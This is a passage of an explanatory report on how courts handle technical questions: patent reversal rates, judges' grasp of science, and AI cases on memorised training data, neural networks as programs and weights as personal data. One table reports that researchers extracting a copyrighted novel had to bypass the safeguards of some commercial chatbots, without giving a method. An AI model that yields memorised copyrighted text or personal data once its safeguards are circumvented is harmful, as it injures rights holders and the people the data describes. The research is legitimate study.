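| Schwartz, 2008 | 1996–2007 | 32.5% | 38.2% | 29.7% |

"Wrong" here means that the Federal Circuit disagreed.

The figures depend on which appeals a researcher counts. Christian Chu found a figure of 44 per cent for January 1998 to April 2000, but he left out appeals in which the Federal Circuit affirmed the trial judge without an opinion. Schwartz included 206 of these among his 952 cases, and leaving them out would have raised his figure from 38 to about 49 per cent.

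### Why a reversal is not proof of error

Suppose a term has two possible meanings, and the trial judge and the appeals court each choose the right one 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other:

Trial judge right, appeals court wrong: 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%

Trial judge wrong, appeals court right: 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%

The two courts disagree 32 per cent of the time, close to the rates in the table, and the trial judge is right in half of those disagreements. Both courts are wrong in another 4 per cent of cases, and these cases count as successes in the figures.

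The Federal Circuit is probably more accurate than the trial judges, because it can read their reasoning and construes claims far more often. Its judges also rarely disagreed with each other, dissenting on only 15 of the 496 terms in Moore's first study. But unanimous panels could still contradict each other. Moore describes two cases about the same patent on flexible spectacle frames, which required "greater than 3% elasticity". If a frame is bent so that the metal stretches by 5 per cent, one reading requires the metal to recover only 3 of those 5 points, which leaves the frame slightly bent, while the other requires it to spring back completely. In 1996 three judges unanimously accepted the first reading. In 1997 three judges, one of whom had also sat on the earlier case, unanimously adopted the second after seeing the same patent, drawings and Patent Office records.

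This dispute was about what the patent's author meant, and nobody had misunderstood how metal bends. Many reversals come from disputes like this, so the reversal rate is a poor measure of misclassification.

Litigants also choose which rulings to appeal. Suppose trial judges make 1,000 rulings and get 100 of them wrong. If the losers appeal 90 of the wrong rulings and 180 of the correct ones, an infallible appeals court will reverse a third of the appeals, although only a tenth of the rulings were wrong. The reversal rate could also understate how often judges err. Moore notes that, according to one economic theory, the parties settle when a ruling is clearly right or clearly wrong, so appeals consist mostly of close calls. She doubts that this theory fits appeals, because courts usually affirm about 80 per cent of them.

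### The sudden fall after 2005

The Federal Circuit's reversal rate later fell from 44 per cent in 2004 to 16.5 per cent in 2009, according to Anderson and Menell's *Informal Deference* (2013), which studied appeals from 2000 to 2011. Every judge on the court became more likely to affirm, and the reversal rate fell for nearly every kind of technology.

The reversal rate fell immediately after *Phillips v. AWH* (2005), in which the full Federal Circuit tried to clarify how judges should read patent claims, according to the patent law blog Written Description (2013). If the drop had come only from trial judges learning from the decision, it should have been gradual, as their new rulings came up on appeal. Anderson and Menell therefore concluded that the appeals judges had begun to defer to trial judges while still claiming to decide afresh.

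Their explanation is plausible, but a change in the law could also have lowered the reversal rate immediately if it happened to favour readings that trial judges had already adopted. This seems to have happened in a decking case that Schwartz describes. A trial judge had held that "board" in a patent meant a piece of wood cut from a log. The Federal Circuit rejected that reading in 2004, then reheard the case after *Phillips* and accepted the reading in 2005. On either explanation, much of the fall in reversals came from a change at the appeals court, so it does not show that trial judges had come to understand technology better.

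The Supreme Court changed the standard of review in *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015). Teva's patent specified a "molecular weight" for a drug whose molecules vary in size, and the term could refer to any of three averages. Take a sample of three molecules that weigh 10, 10 and 40 units:

Most common weight: 10

Ordinary average: (10 + 10 + 40) ÷ 3 = 20

Average weighted by mass: (10 × 10 + 10 × 10 + 40 × 40) ÷ 60 = 30

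The trial judge heard from experts and decided which average a chemist would take the patent to mean. Flibbert and Johns (2015) explain that the Federal Circuit must now accept factual findings like this one unless they are clearly wrong. Reversal rates from before 2015 are therefore not comparable with later ones.

### Does practice help?

Schwartz asked whether judges improve after the Federal Circuit reviews their work. If they do, their reversal rates should fall with each appeal.

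| Earlier claim construction appeals from the same judge | Cases | Overturned because of claim construction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 453 | 29.6% |
| 1 | 197 | 27.4% |
| 2 | 106 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 56 | 28.6% |
| 4 | 30 | 50.0% |
| 5 or more | 72 | 27.8% |

He found no clear sign that judges improved with experience, and one judge said she "might as well throw darts". Judges who had handled more than 150 patent lawsuits did about as well as those who had handled ten or fewer.

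A modest improvement is still possible, because the last row covers only 72 cases and the true rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 38 per cent. Schwartz offers three explanations for the lack of a trend: claim terms may have no single correct meaning, trial judges may be unable or unwilling to learn, or the Federal Circuit may teach badly. The spectacle and decking cases support the first and third explanations, since a trial judge who followed the Federal Circuit's first answer would have been wrong under its second.

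In 2011 Congress set up a ten-year pilot programme in fourteen district courts to test whether practice helps judges decide patent cases. Judges in those courts could pass patent cases to colleagues who had volunteered to hear more of them. Lamar Smith, who supported the plan, had told the U.S. House of Representatives in 2006 that "Practice makes perfect, or at least better," and the House had printed both of Moore's articles in the record of a hearing on patent litigation.

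In *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*, Amy Semet examined more than 20,000 cases filed in the programme's first five years, nearly 300 of which had led to an appeal ruling on patent law. The Federal Circuit did not reverse judges who had volunteered for the programme less often than other judges, even after she allowed for other differences between the cases. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, reviewed the programme in 2016 and 2019. According to the legal journalist Ryan Davis, it found that the volunteers' cases moved somewhat faster, but the Federal Circuit affirmed most decisions whether or not the judge was in the programme. With so few reversals, a real gain in accuracy would have been hard to detect.

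### Specialists and advisers

Schwartz found no evidence that specialist judges at the International Trade Commission construed patent claims more accurately than district judges, who are generalists. The Commission is a federal agency with its own judges for patent disputes over imports, and most of their work concerns patents. The comparison is weak, because few of the Commission's decisions reached the Federal Circuit and the Commission hears a different mix of cases.

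A Patent Office board of judges with scientific training reconsiders granted patents. Sterne Kessler's *Federal Circuit IP Appeals* (2024) reports that the Federal Circuit affirmed 83 per cent of the board's decisions in such proceedings in 2023, and between 73 and 83 per cent in each of the last seven years. These figures look better than those for trial judges in the 1990s, but they cover every issue in a case, and the Federal Circuit defers to the board's findings of fact. We can also learn little from them about agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission, whose classifications often depended on policy.

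When Moore wrote, four of the Federal Circuit's twelve active judges had technical backgrounds, and they were no more or less likely than their colleagues to reject a trial judge's reading. Their training may still have made them more accurate, because judges who reverse equally often can differ in how often they are right.

A generalist judge can also get help by appointing her own expert, hiring a technical adviser, or asking the parties for a tutorial on the technology before the hearing. According to Moore, some judges construe claims from written arguments alone, while others hold a short trial with expert witnesses. Researchers could compare how the two groups fare on appeal, but judges probably ask for more help in harder cases, which would make the help look less effective than it is.

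Expert advice is most useful when a decision depends on a factual question that has an answer. An embryologist could have quickly corrected the EU court's 2011 mistake about unfertilised eggs. But a carpenter could not have told the Federal Circuit whether the decking patent's author meant "board" to include plastic planks.

### What judges know about science

Surveys test judges' knowledge more directly. In 1993 the Supreme Court held in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* that federal judges must check whether scientific evidence is reliable before a jury hears it, and many states adopted similar rules. The Court suggested asking, among other things, whether a theory is falsifiable and what a technique's error rate is. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would prove it wrong. The claim that unfertilised human eggs cannot develop into babies is falsifiable because a single live birth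 from such an egg would disprove it. The error rate is how often a method gives a wrong answer. If a matching technique wrongly links one innocent person in a hundred to a crime scene, a search of 10,000 innocent people will produce about 100 false matches.

Sophia Gatowski and her colleagues surveyed 400 state judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). The judges overwhelmingly supported their new role of screening scientific evidence, but only 5 per cent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4 per cent of error rates. The researchers used a random sample, and 71 per cent of the judges they approached took part in the first stage, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the result.

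However, the judges had to explain these ideas in a telephone interview. In court, a judge has briefs, experts and time to read, and may be able to follow an argument about false matches without knowing how to define an error rate. The survey shows that many judges depend on the parties to explain basic scientific concepts, but not how often they then decide wrongly.

A later study, CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), addresses somewhat different questions. It covers 164 judges from 39 states who had attended courses at the National Judicial College. On average they underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did. By their own estimates, judges with more training excluded more evidence. Training may have made them stricter, or sceptical judges may seek out more training. Because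 all these judges had taken courses, the results do not show that judges in general have improved since 2001.

*What Do the Gatekeepers See?* draws on interviews with 41 judges in a state that still used an older test, which asks whether scientists in the field generally accept a method. It found that the general reputation of forensic evidence strongly influenced these judges. The test partly encourages this, but a method can be well known from years of use in court without scientists ever having tested it properly.

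### What this says about AI cases

None of these figures is an error rate for AI cases. Patent judges interpret one phrase at a time, in a document that describes the invention in detail, and a single court hears every appeal. AI disputes involve copyright, privacy, export controls and many other areas of law, and the appeals go to different courts. Many recent rulings have not been through an appeal.

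The patent studies are more useful as a guide to interpreting reversals. When a higher court overturns a ruling about AI, it may have corrected a description of the model, or it may have accepted the description and read the statute differently. In the *Emotional Perception* case, four British tribunals considered in turn whether a neural network is a computer program. Counting their disagreements would not show which of them, if any, misunderstood neural networks.

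Appeal statistics also miss cases in which nobody examines the technology. Selbst and colleagues cite rulings in which appeals courts in Florida and Arizona refused to order the release of source code for breath-testing machines because the defendants had not shown that they needed it. A fault in the code could have affected many convictions without any judge describing the machine incorrectly. The same could happen with an AI system that a court treats as a trade secret.

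A better study would take a random sample of AI rulings and list every statement in them about how a model works. Engineers who did not know which side won could mark each statement as right, wrong or disputed. Lawyers could then judge whether correcting the wrong ones might have changed the result. This would be slow, and the engineers would sometimes disagree, but it would measure misclassification directly instead of inferring it from reversals.

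## 2023–2026: Do model weights contain copies of their training data?

In November 2025, the High Court in London held that an image generator did not contain copies of the photographs used to train it. Within a week, a regional court in Munich held that the models behind ChatGPT did contain copies of song lyrics.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than a hundred copyright lawsuits over generative AI were pending in 2026. Most concern training or outputs. The weights matter separately because a model that contains a copy of a book may infringe copyright even if nobody prompts it to output the book.

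### How a text can be in the weights

A model has *memorised* a text if its weights encode the text closely enough for someone to reproduce it. *Extraction* means prompting the model so that it outputs the memorised text.

A language model produces text one token at a time. It uses its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. After "The dog barked at the", for example, "cat" might get a higher probability than "moon". Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can lead to different outputs if the software picks at random according to the probabilities, but the output is normally the same every time if it always picks the most likely token.

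The probability that a model will output a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a passage of 50 tokens, small differences in each token's probability have a huge effect:

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 1 in 10³⁵ |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Most sentences in a novel could continue in several sensible ways, so even an excellent guesser would not get 50 tokens in a row right. A model that reliably gets 50 consecutive tokens of a passage right has almost certainly memorised it. Researchers usually cannot say which weights encode the passage, and infer from the model's outputs that the weights contain it.

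### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, which took about 27,000 tests for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in a thousand attempts.

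Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights and had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely. Throughout both books, the model assigned a probability above 95 per cent to the next 50 tokens of the text, as in the last row of the table. Earlier Meta models of similar size had memorised much less of the two books.

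The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening words of the Harry Potter book. It produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, which scored 99.2 per cent on a measure of textual similarity to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting or arose because the model used American spelling and the researchers compared its output with the British edition.

The same method failed on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in Llama's training data. The researchers tried prompts of various lengths, and each time the model wrote something other than the book's text. In one attempt it named the hero, James Stark, who did not appear in the prompt, so it had retained something about the book but apparently not its text. A failed extraction is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better method might find text that this one missed.

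To check whether the successes were lucky guesses, the researchers tested the models on books published after training, including sequels to books in the training data. The highest probability they found for a passage from these books was about 10⁻¹⁶, ten trillion times lower than their threshold.

### Tests on commercial models

Companies that offer chatbots train them to refuse some requests and may filter their outputs. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether they could still extract books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the start of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel they recovered in long, nearly exact passages.

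| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Harry Potter was unusual, as most of the researchers' experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered no more than 10 per cent of the text. The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which shows that its safeguards worked better but not that the rest of the book was missing from its weights. All four models have since been superseded, and these figures may not apply to their successors.

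### Getty's photographs

The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. The photo agency Getty Images sued the model's developer, Stability AI. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, but it still argued that Stability had unlawfully imported the finished model. UK law forbids businesses from importing an "infringing copy" of a work if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

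Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) that an "article" need not be a physical object, so a file of model weights could be one. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because training them had involved copying its photographs. It did not argue that the weights stored the photographs. On Getty's reading, infringement would have depended on how the weights were made, regardless of what they contained.

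The judge rejected this, holding that Stable Diffusion did not "store or reproduce" Getty's works and never had. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* (Wyczik, 2025) contrasts this finding with the Munich ruling. The Act's reference to how an article is made gave Getty's reading some support, but one would naturally expect an infringing copy to be a copy of something. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

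She also relied on expert evidence that the weights do not directly store the pixel values of the training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on them. Both statements are true in general, but neither shows that a particular picture is missing from the weights. A JPEG file doesn't directly store pixel values either, but rounded numbers that describe patterns of light and colour, from which software rebuilds the picture. If the same picture appears hundreds of times in the training data, its small effects add up.

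### Less than two bytes per picture

The evidence in *Getty* also included a comparison of sizes. The training images took up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as much space as the 3.44 gigabytes of weights. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability at the time, said in 2022 that the company had used 2 billion images. On that figure, the average space per image was:

3,440,000,000 bytes ÷ 2,000,000,000 images = 1.72 bytes per image

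The weights hold less data per training image than two letters of plain text take up, so they cannot contain recognisable copies of all the training images, or even of a large share of them.

But an average does not rule out copies of some of the images. Mostaque's figures of 100 terabytes and 2 billion images imply that a typical image file was about 50,000 bytes. If just 1 per cent of the space in the weights encoded particular pictures, it could hold about 690 such files without further compression:

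34,400,000 bytes ÷ 50,000 bytes = 688 images

In 2023, researchers extracted close copies of some training images from Stable Diffusion, mainly ones that appeared many times in the training data. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) notes that Getty got the model to reproduce its watermark by using prompts that imitated its captions. One would expect a model to memorise a watermark that appears on a great many pictures, so reproducing it doesn't show that the model had memorised any of the photographs underneath.

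The ruling does not look like a misclassification, because nobody showed that the judge's finding was wrong about the works in dispute. But the finding does not prove that image models never contain copies.

### The song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. It had obtained the lyrics from ChatGPT with simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models contain statistical patterns, not texts, and that users are responsible for what they prompt a model to produce.

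In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the court reasoned roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics.
2. ChatGPT could output recognisable versions of them in response to simple prompts.
3. The lyrics were too long and distinctive for this to be a coincidence, so the weights must encode them.
4. EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". It therefore doesn't matter that the lyrics are spread across many numbers that nobody can read directly.

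EU law also has an exception for *text and data mining*, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The court accepted that this could cover the copies OpenAI made to prepare its training data. It did not extend the exception to lyrics that remained in the finished model, because keeping a text is different from analysing it.

Wyczik argues that the court mistook AI training for copying. He objects that language models store statistical relationships, and that some of the passages were very short, including a chorus of 25 words. But a short passage can be good evidence of memorisation. Even if someone who didn't know the song could guess each next word of the chorus correctly half the time, they would have about a 1 in 34 million chance of getting all 25 right. The court could reasonably conclude that the model had memorised the chorus, but the chorus alone doesn't show that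 it had memorised the whole song.

He also cites an estimate that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, or 450 megabytes for a model with a billion weights. He takes this as a sign that models cannot store entire works word for word. But *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so at one byte per character, 450 megabytes would hold about 1,660 books of that length. His reasoning repeats the mistake of using the average space per picture to conclude that no pictures are stored. Lemley and Cooper add that the estimate comes from experiments on small models and may not apply to commercial ones.

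Wyczik's legal argument is more promising. Another exception in EU law allows the incidental inclusion of a work in "other material". The Munich court held that this other material must itself be a work, which model weights are not. Wyczik points out that the law says "material", and that OpenAI did not intend to store any lyrics. OpenAI has appealed the ruling.

### How far do the two rulings conflict?

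UK and EU law are similar on what counts as a copy. Under the UK statute, copying includes "storing the work in any medium by electronic means", so a London court could also treat memorised lyrics as a copy. The Munich court did not hold that a model contains all of its training data.

The larger differences are in the models and the evidence. GEMA showed that a text model could output the works in dispute, and argued that those works were in its weights. Getty sued over an image model and did not argue that the model stored the photographs. Both rulings can be right, because a model can contain one work and not another.

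A second Munich case, against the music generator Suno, shows that a description of training can easily mislead. According to Conventus Law, Suno trained its models in the United States on millions of recordings, including six works at issue in the case, and stored the finished model on servers in Germany. The company first converted the sound into numbers and rounded them to a limited set of levels. Conventus Law says the recordings are not in the finished model because this rounding discards fine detail.

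An MP3 file discards detail and is still a copy of the song, so a model that discards detail could also contain copies of its training data. Rounding may well prevent a model from storing an exact recording, but a melody and its lyrics can survive a lot of rounding. Someone would have to test what the model can produce to find out whether the melody and lyrics survived.

### Washington, Delhi and Luxembourg

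No US court had decided by August 2026 whether weights can contain a copy of a memorised work. Several had rejected the broader claim that a model is a "derivative work" of everything in its training data, which one judge called "nonsensical". Those rulings were about training in general, so they do not cover a case like the Harry Potter experiment, where a model can reproduce a particular text.

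In a draft report published in May 2025, the US Copyright Office reasoned that model weights are stored in a lasting form, so they can be a copy of a work if they have retained substantial protected parts of it. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case in support. But since 1976 the Copyright Act has allowed for copies that people can perceive only with a machine, which the piano-roll case had excluded, so the Office's reading is at least a natural one.

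The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024. The court framed separate questions about storing ANI's news for training and using it to generate answers. Neither question mentions the weights, although "storing" could cover both the files used in training and anything the finished model retains. Distinguishing the two would help, because a developer can delete its training files without changing the model.

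*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, says that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced the articles in the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the court, recommended that the judges not answer the questions about training. According to the CJEU's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained its models on these articles.

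*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises that the text and data mining exception generally allows training. Szpunar considers the trained model itself under a separate heading, in the part on questions he regards as hypothetical. He warns that some of his views on such matters are provisional and that he may refine them in future cases. His opinion does not bind the court, which had only begun its deliberations when he delivered it.

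The rest of the case concerns Gemini's ability to look up a news article on the web and use it to write an answer. Gemini may reproduce an article this way even if its weights contain none of it. Szpunar thinks this can infringe a publisher's rights, for instance if the answer reuses so much of the article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original. A chatbot's output is therefore evidence of what is in its weights only if the chatbot could not look up the text when it answered.

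### Does extraction prove that there is a copy?

When the *New York Times* alleged that OpenAI's models had memorised its articles, the economist Tyler Cowen replied that a toothpick would infringe copyright too. He argued that if you measured its length precisely enough and converted the number into binary and then into English, you could find any article in it.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, argue that a model is not a neutral tool like the toothpick, because training makes it much more likely to produce some texts than others. Getting an article out of the toothpick requires someone who already has the article to work out how to measure it, whereas Llama produced the rest of Harry Potter when given only the opening words. Cooper and Grimmelmann say a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact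 copy of a substantial portion of it. They consider such a model a "copy" in the sense used by copyright law, although the copy may still be lawful.

Haviv and colleagues argue that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A model may memorise things that copyright does not protect, such as facts or standard phrases. It may also infringe without memorising a novel's text, because copyright can cover the characters and plot as well as the exact words. Llama did not reproduce the text of *Sandman Slim*, for example, but a new story about its protagonist, James Stark, might still infringe Kadrey's rights.

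They also doubt that a successful extraction shows that the model contains a copy. The person doing the extraction supplies a prompt, often taken from the work itself, and has to know what to look for. They compare extraction to reconstructing pictures from brain scans. The scans contain information about what a person saw, but the researchers' software fills in a great deal from what it has learned about other pictures, so nobody would say the brain contains a copy of the picture.

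Lemley and Cooper reply that in the brain studies a separate system produces the picture, whereas a language model produces the text itself. Their reply is convincing for the Harry Potter experiment, because a few opening words cannot supply 304 pages. The objection is stronger against the tests with 50-token prompts, in which the researchers supplied as much text as they got back. But the probabilities were very low for books published after training, which suggests that such a prompt is not enough if the model was not trained on the book.

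A better example, from Haviv and colleagues, is an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has. It holds as much information as an ordinary PDF, but arguably is not a copy of the document. If so, copyright depends on whether people can get the work out, not just on whether the information is there. Applied to Llama, this argument favours J.K. Rowling, because the "key" to Harry Potter is the text on the book's first page, which anyone with a copy can use as a prompt.

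### How easy must extraction be?

Lemley and Cooper build their legal test on this point. They expect US courts to take a functional approach and find a copy only if it is straightforward to extract the work. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, and Cooper worked on both sets of book experiments. The test gives neither side a complete victory:

- **Easy to extract:** Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel.
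- **Never extracted:** It probably does not contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, as far as current methods can show.
- **Extracted once in hundreds or thousands of attempts:** The model probably contains only the "ingredients" of the work, and the copy comes into being when the model outputs it.

Lemley and Cooper compare the last group to a huge tree in which each token is a branch. If a model outputs a passage from a book once in a thousand attempts, it outputs something else the other 999 times. It would be odd to say that all those other texts were already stored in the model, since a model can produce more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They conclude that the passage from the book was probably not stored there either.

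This argument is weaker than it looks, as they partly acknowledge. The passage may have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each of the other outputs has a probability of 1 in 100 million, because the model was trained on the book. The number of attempts also depends on the method. Software that picks tokens at random may need a thousand attempts to produce the passage, but software that searches for the most likely sequence can often find a nearly exact version on the first. The test could therefore give different results for the same weights.

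The test therefore needs a limit on effort, like the limit on time, skill and equipment in *VanDerStok*, the gun-kit case. A court could ask, for example, whether an ordinary user with standard software and only the opening of the book could extract a substantial part of it within an hour. Wyczik's proposal, that a copy exists only if people can perceive it through "normal use of the medium", similarly leaves open whether normal use includes asking a chatbot to recite a book.

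Even with such a limit, better methods could turn a lawful model into an infringing one without any change to its weights. That is awkward for developers, but it does not make the test arbitrary, because what a model contains is a question of fact and a court can decide only on the evidence that exists at the time.

### Downloading open weights

If weights contain a copy of a book, anyone who copies the weights also copies the book. A company that installs Llama 3.1 70B on three servers would make three more copies of Harry Potter, even if its staff used the model only to summarise invoices. A developer that publishes its weights would make or enable many more copies than one that keeps them on its own servers.

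Lemley and Cooper think it makes little sense to expose open models to greater liability just because of how developers distribute them. However, they also suggest that courts might ignore a copy that users cannot practically extract, and distribution can affect how easy extraction is. A company that runs a chatbot can filter its outputs, but somebody who downloads the weights can run them without those filters. The same model might then infringe when run on a customer's server but not when run in the developer's own service.

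A downloader in the US could still argue fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. In 2025 two judges in California accepted it for training language models, and Lemley and Cooper argue that similar reasoning could protect a memorised work that the model never outputs. If the defence failed, a court could award damages or order the destruction of the infringing copy, which here would be the model. The *New York Times* has asked for destruction in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Removing only the memorised work is very difficult and can make the model worse at other tasks.

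Before installing a model, a company can check whether the model has memorised a particular book, using the method Cooper and colleagues applied to their 200 books. It cannot realistically do so for every work in the training data, which developers often do not disclose. Having to test each work separately is also a problem for copyright owners. An author who wants to sue on behalf of thousands of others may find that the model has memorised her book but hardly any of theirs.

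## 2024–2026: Are model weights programs, personal data or controlled exports?

Laws other than copyright can also apply to model weights. Judges have had to decide whether a neural network is a computer program, privacy regulators whether weights contain personal data, and export officials whether sending weights abroad should require a licence.

### A network that recommends songs

Emotional Perception AI, a British company, applied for a patent on a system that recommends songs, videos or texts likely to evoke the same emotions as one the user already likes. The system uses an artificial neural network, a layered version of the weighted sums in the taxi-fare example. Faegre Drinker's *UK Supreme Court Sets New Standard for AI Patentability* (2026) explains that training aligns a file's measurable properties, such as tempo and tone, with the emotions people perceive in it.

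Suppose two songs seem similar based on people's descriptions, 0.2 apart on some scale. The network, using only their measurable properties, puts them 0.7 apart. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's figure closer to 0.2. The trained network can then estimate how far a new song is from others, even if nobody has described it.

UK law excludes "programs for computers" from patents, but only if the application covers a program "as such". Four tribunals considered whether that exclusion applied.

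| Tribunal | Date | Is the network a program? | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent office hearing officer | June 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| High Court | November 2023 | No | No |
| Court of Appeal | July 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Supreme Court | February 2026 | Yes | No |

In the High Court, Mr Justice Mann distinguished the program that trains a network from the trained network. According to CMS's *Emotional perception reaches the top*, he thought the trained network applies its own weights without relying on instructions. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss held that the weights are instructions and that any machine that processes information is a computer. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn notes that the Supreme Court rejected this definition of a computer because it would cover a basic oven or a smoke detector.

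The UK Supreme Court's *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) defined a program as a set of instructions that any kind of computer can follow to manipulate data in a desired way. The judges did not want to limit the word to ordinary digital computers, because that would exclude analogue and quantum machines. They reasoned that a neural network cannot be a type of hardware, since the same network can run on many types, and that it is a program because it specifies how whatever machine it runs on should turn input numbers into output numbers.

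According to IPPT's summary of the judgment, *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026), a network is still a program if a manufacturer fixes its weights permanently in a circuit, and even though a computer, not a person, produced its instructions during training.

### A program, but not excluded

The company still won its appeal. For twenty years British courts had asked whether an invention made a new technical contribution, and had ignored any contribution that came only from a program. The UK Supreme Court replaced this test with the European Patent Office's "any hardware" approach, under which an application passes the first stage if the invention uses any physical hardware, however ordinary. A neural network needs some kind of computer to run, so the company's application was not for a program "as such".

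The judges called this a very low hurdle. Officials then take an "intermediate step", discarding any features that do not contribute to the invention's technical character, before they ask whether what remains is new and inventive. Nobody in the UK had applied this step before, so the judges sent the application back to the hearing officer.

The finding that a network is a program therefore did not affect the result of the appeal. If the judges had agreed with Mann that it isn't one, the application would still have passed the first stage. The finding could matter later, when officials decide which features of the network count as technical.

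### Are weights instructions?

The legal scholar Hannah Yee-Fen Lim thinks the Court of Appeal misunderstood the technology. NTU's *When Courts Misunderstand AI in the Age of Neural Networks* (2025) summarises her argument that weights are data because they are numbers calculated during training, not instructions that tell a machine what to do. Some hardware represents them as electrical resistors, which don't resemble code.

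After one round of training, the taxi-fare model's weights were 0.60 and 1.15. The instruction to the computer is "multiply the distance by 0.60, multiply the waiting time by 1.15, and add the results". The two numbers alone are not an instruction, and could just as well be the prices of two apples. Lim is right about a bare list of weights, but the Supreme Court was considering the whole network, including how its parts connect and what they do with their inputs.

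Ordinary programs also contain numbers. The Apple II instruction that loads 47 into the Y register would have a different effect with another number, and the 47 is plainly part of the program.

Whether something is data or an instruction can depend on which layer of the computer you are describing, much as Newell argued about algorithms in 1986. A file of Python code is data to the software that runs it, but people still call it a program. Lim's objection therefore doesn't settle the matter, even in its stronger form, which is that the computer running a simple network carries out the same multiplications and additions whatever the weights are, while changing the instructions in an ordinary program usually changes the steps.

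Lim also objected to calling a network a machine, and the Supreme Court agreed with her on this point. Her criticism is therefore more damaging to the 2024 judgment than to the one that replaced it.

### Can weights contain personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can be identified. If a model's weights contain such information, anyone who stores or shares the weights needs a legal basis, and the people it describes can ask for access or deletion.

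In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. The commissioner reasoned that software splits names into tokens before training, and that the weights record only relationships between these tokens. On this view, people have rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not over the model. A company could also lawfully use a model whose developer had broken the law during training.

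If the argument about fragments is meant to cover every model, it is a readability error. Llama 3.1 70B was also trained on the first Harry Potter novel as tokens, and it could still reproduce the book. The commissioner's stronger argument was that extracting someone's data may take more work than the law expects anyone to do. That is sometimes true, depending on the model and the person.

In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised them to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood that somebody could extract the data from it directly, or obtain the data through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including the cost,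 time and available technology.

Suppose a model gives a woman's real phone number once in every 100,000 answers to a certain prompt, and a million automated queries cost $100:

1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10 appearances of the real number

If a model gives the real number about ten times and no wrong number more than twice, the real one stands out, and anyone with $100 can find it. But if it gives a thousand wrong numbers about as often as the real one, an attacker learns very little. A regulator therefore needs to know how often the model gives the right answer and how often it gives each wrong one. Good average results are not enough, because the model may have memorised only a few people's details.

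The Board's test fits the facts better than Hamburg's general rule but is harder to apply. A developer cannot check every person in its training data, and a new extraction method can change the answer after the model's release. The Board also left regulators to decide what counts as insignificant.

### Personal data for whom?

In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that data with codes in place of names is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had sent the consultancy Deloitte coded comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. The agency could link the codes to names, but whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte depended on whether it had a reasonable way to do the same.

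The case was not about AI, but the reasoning could apply to weights. A developer that still has its training data can easily check whether a phone number is real, while a company that has only downloaded the weights may be unable to. The same file could then be personal data for the developer but not for the company.

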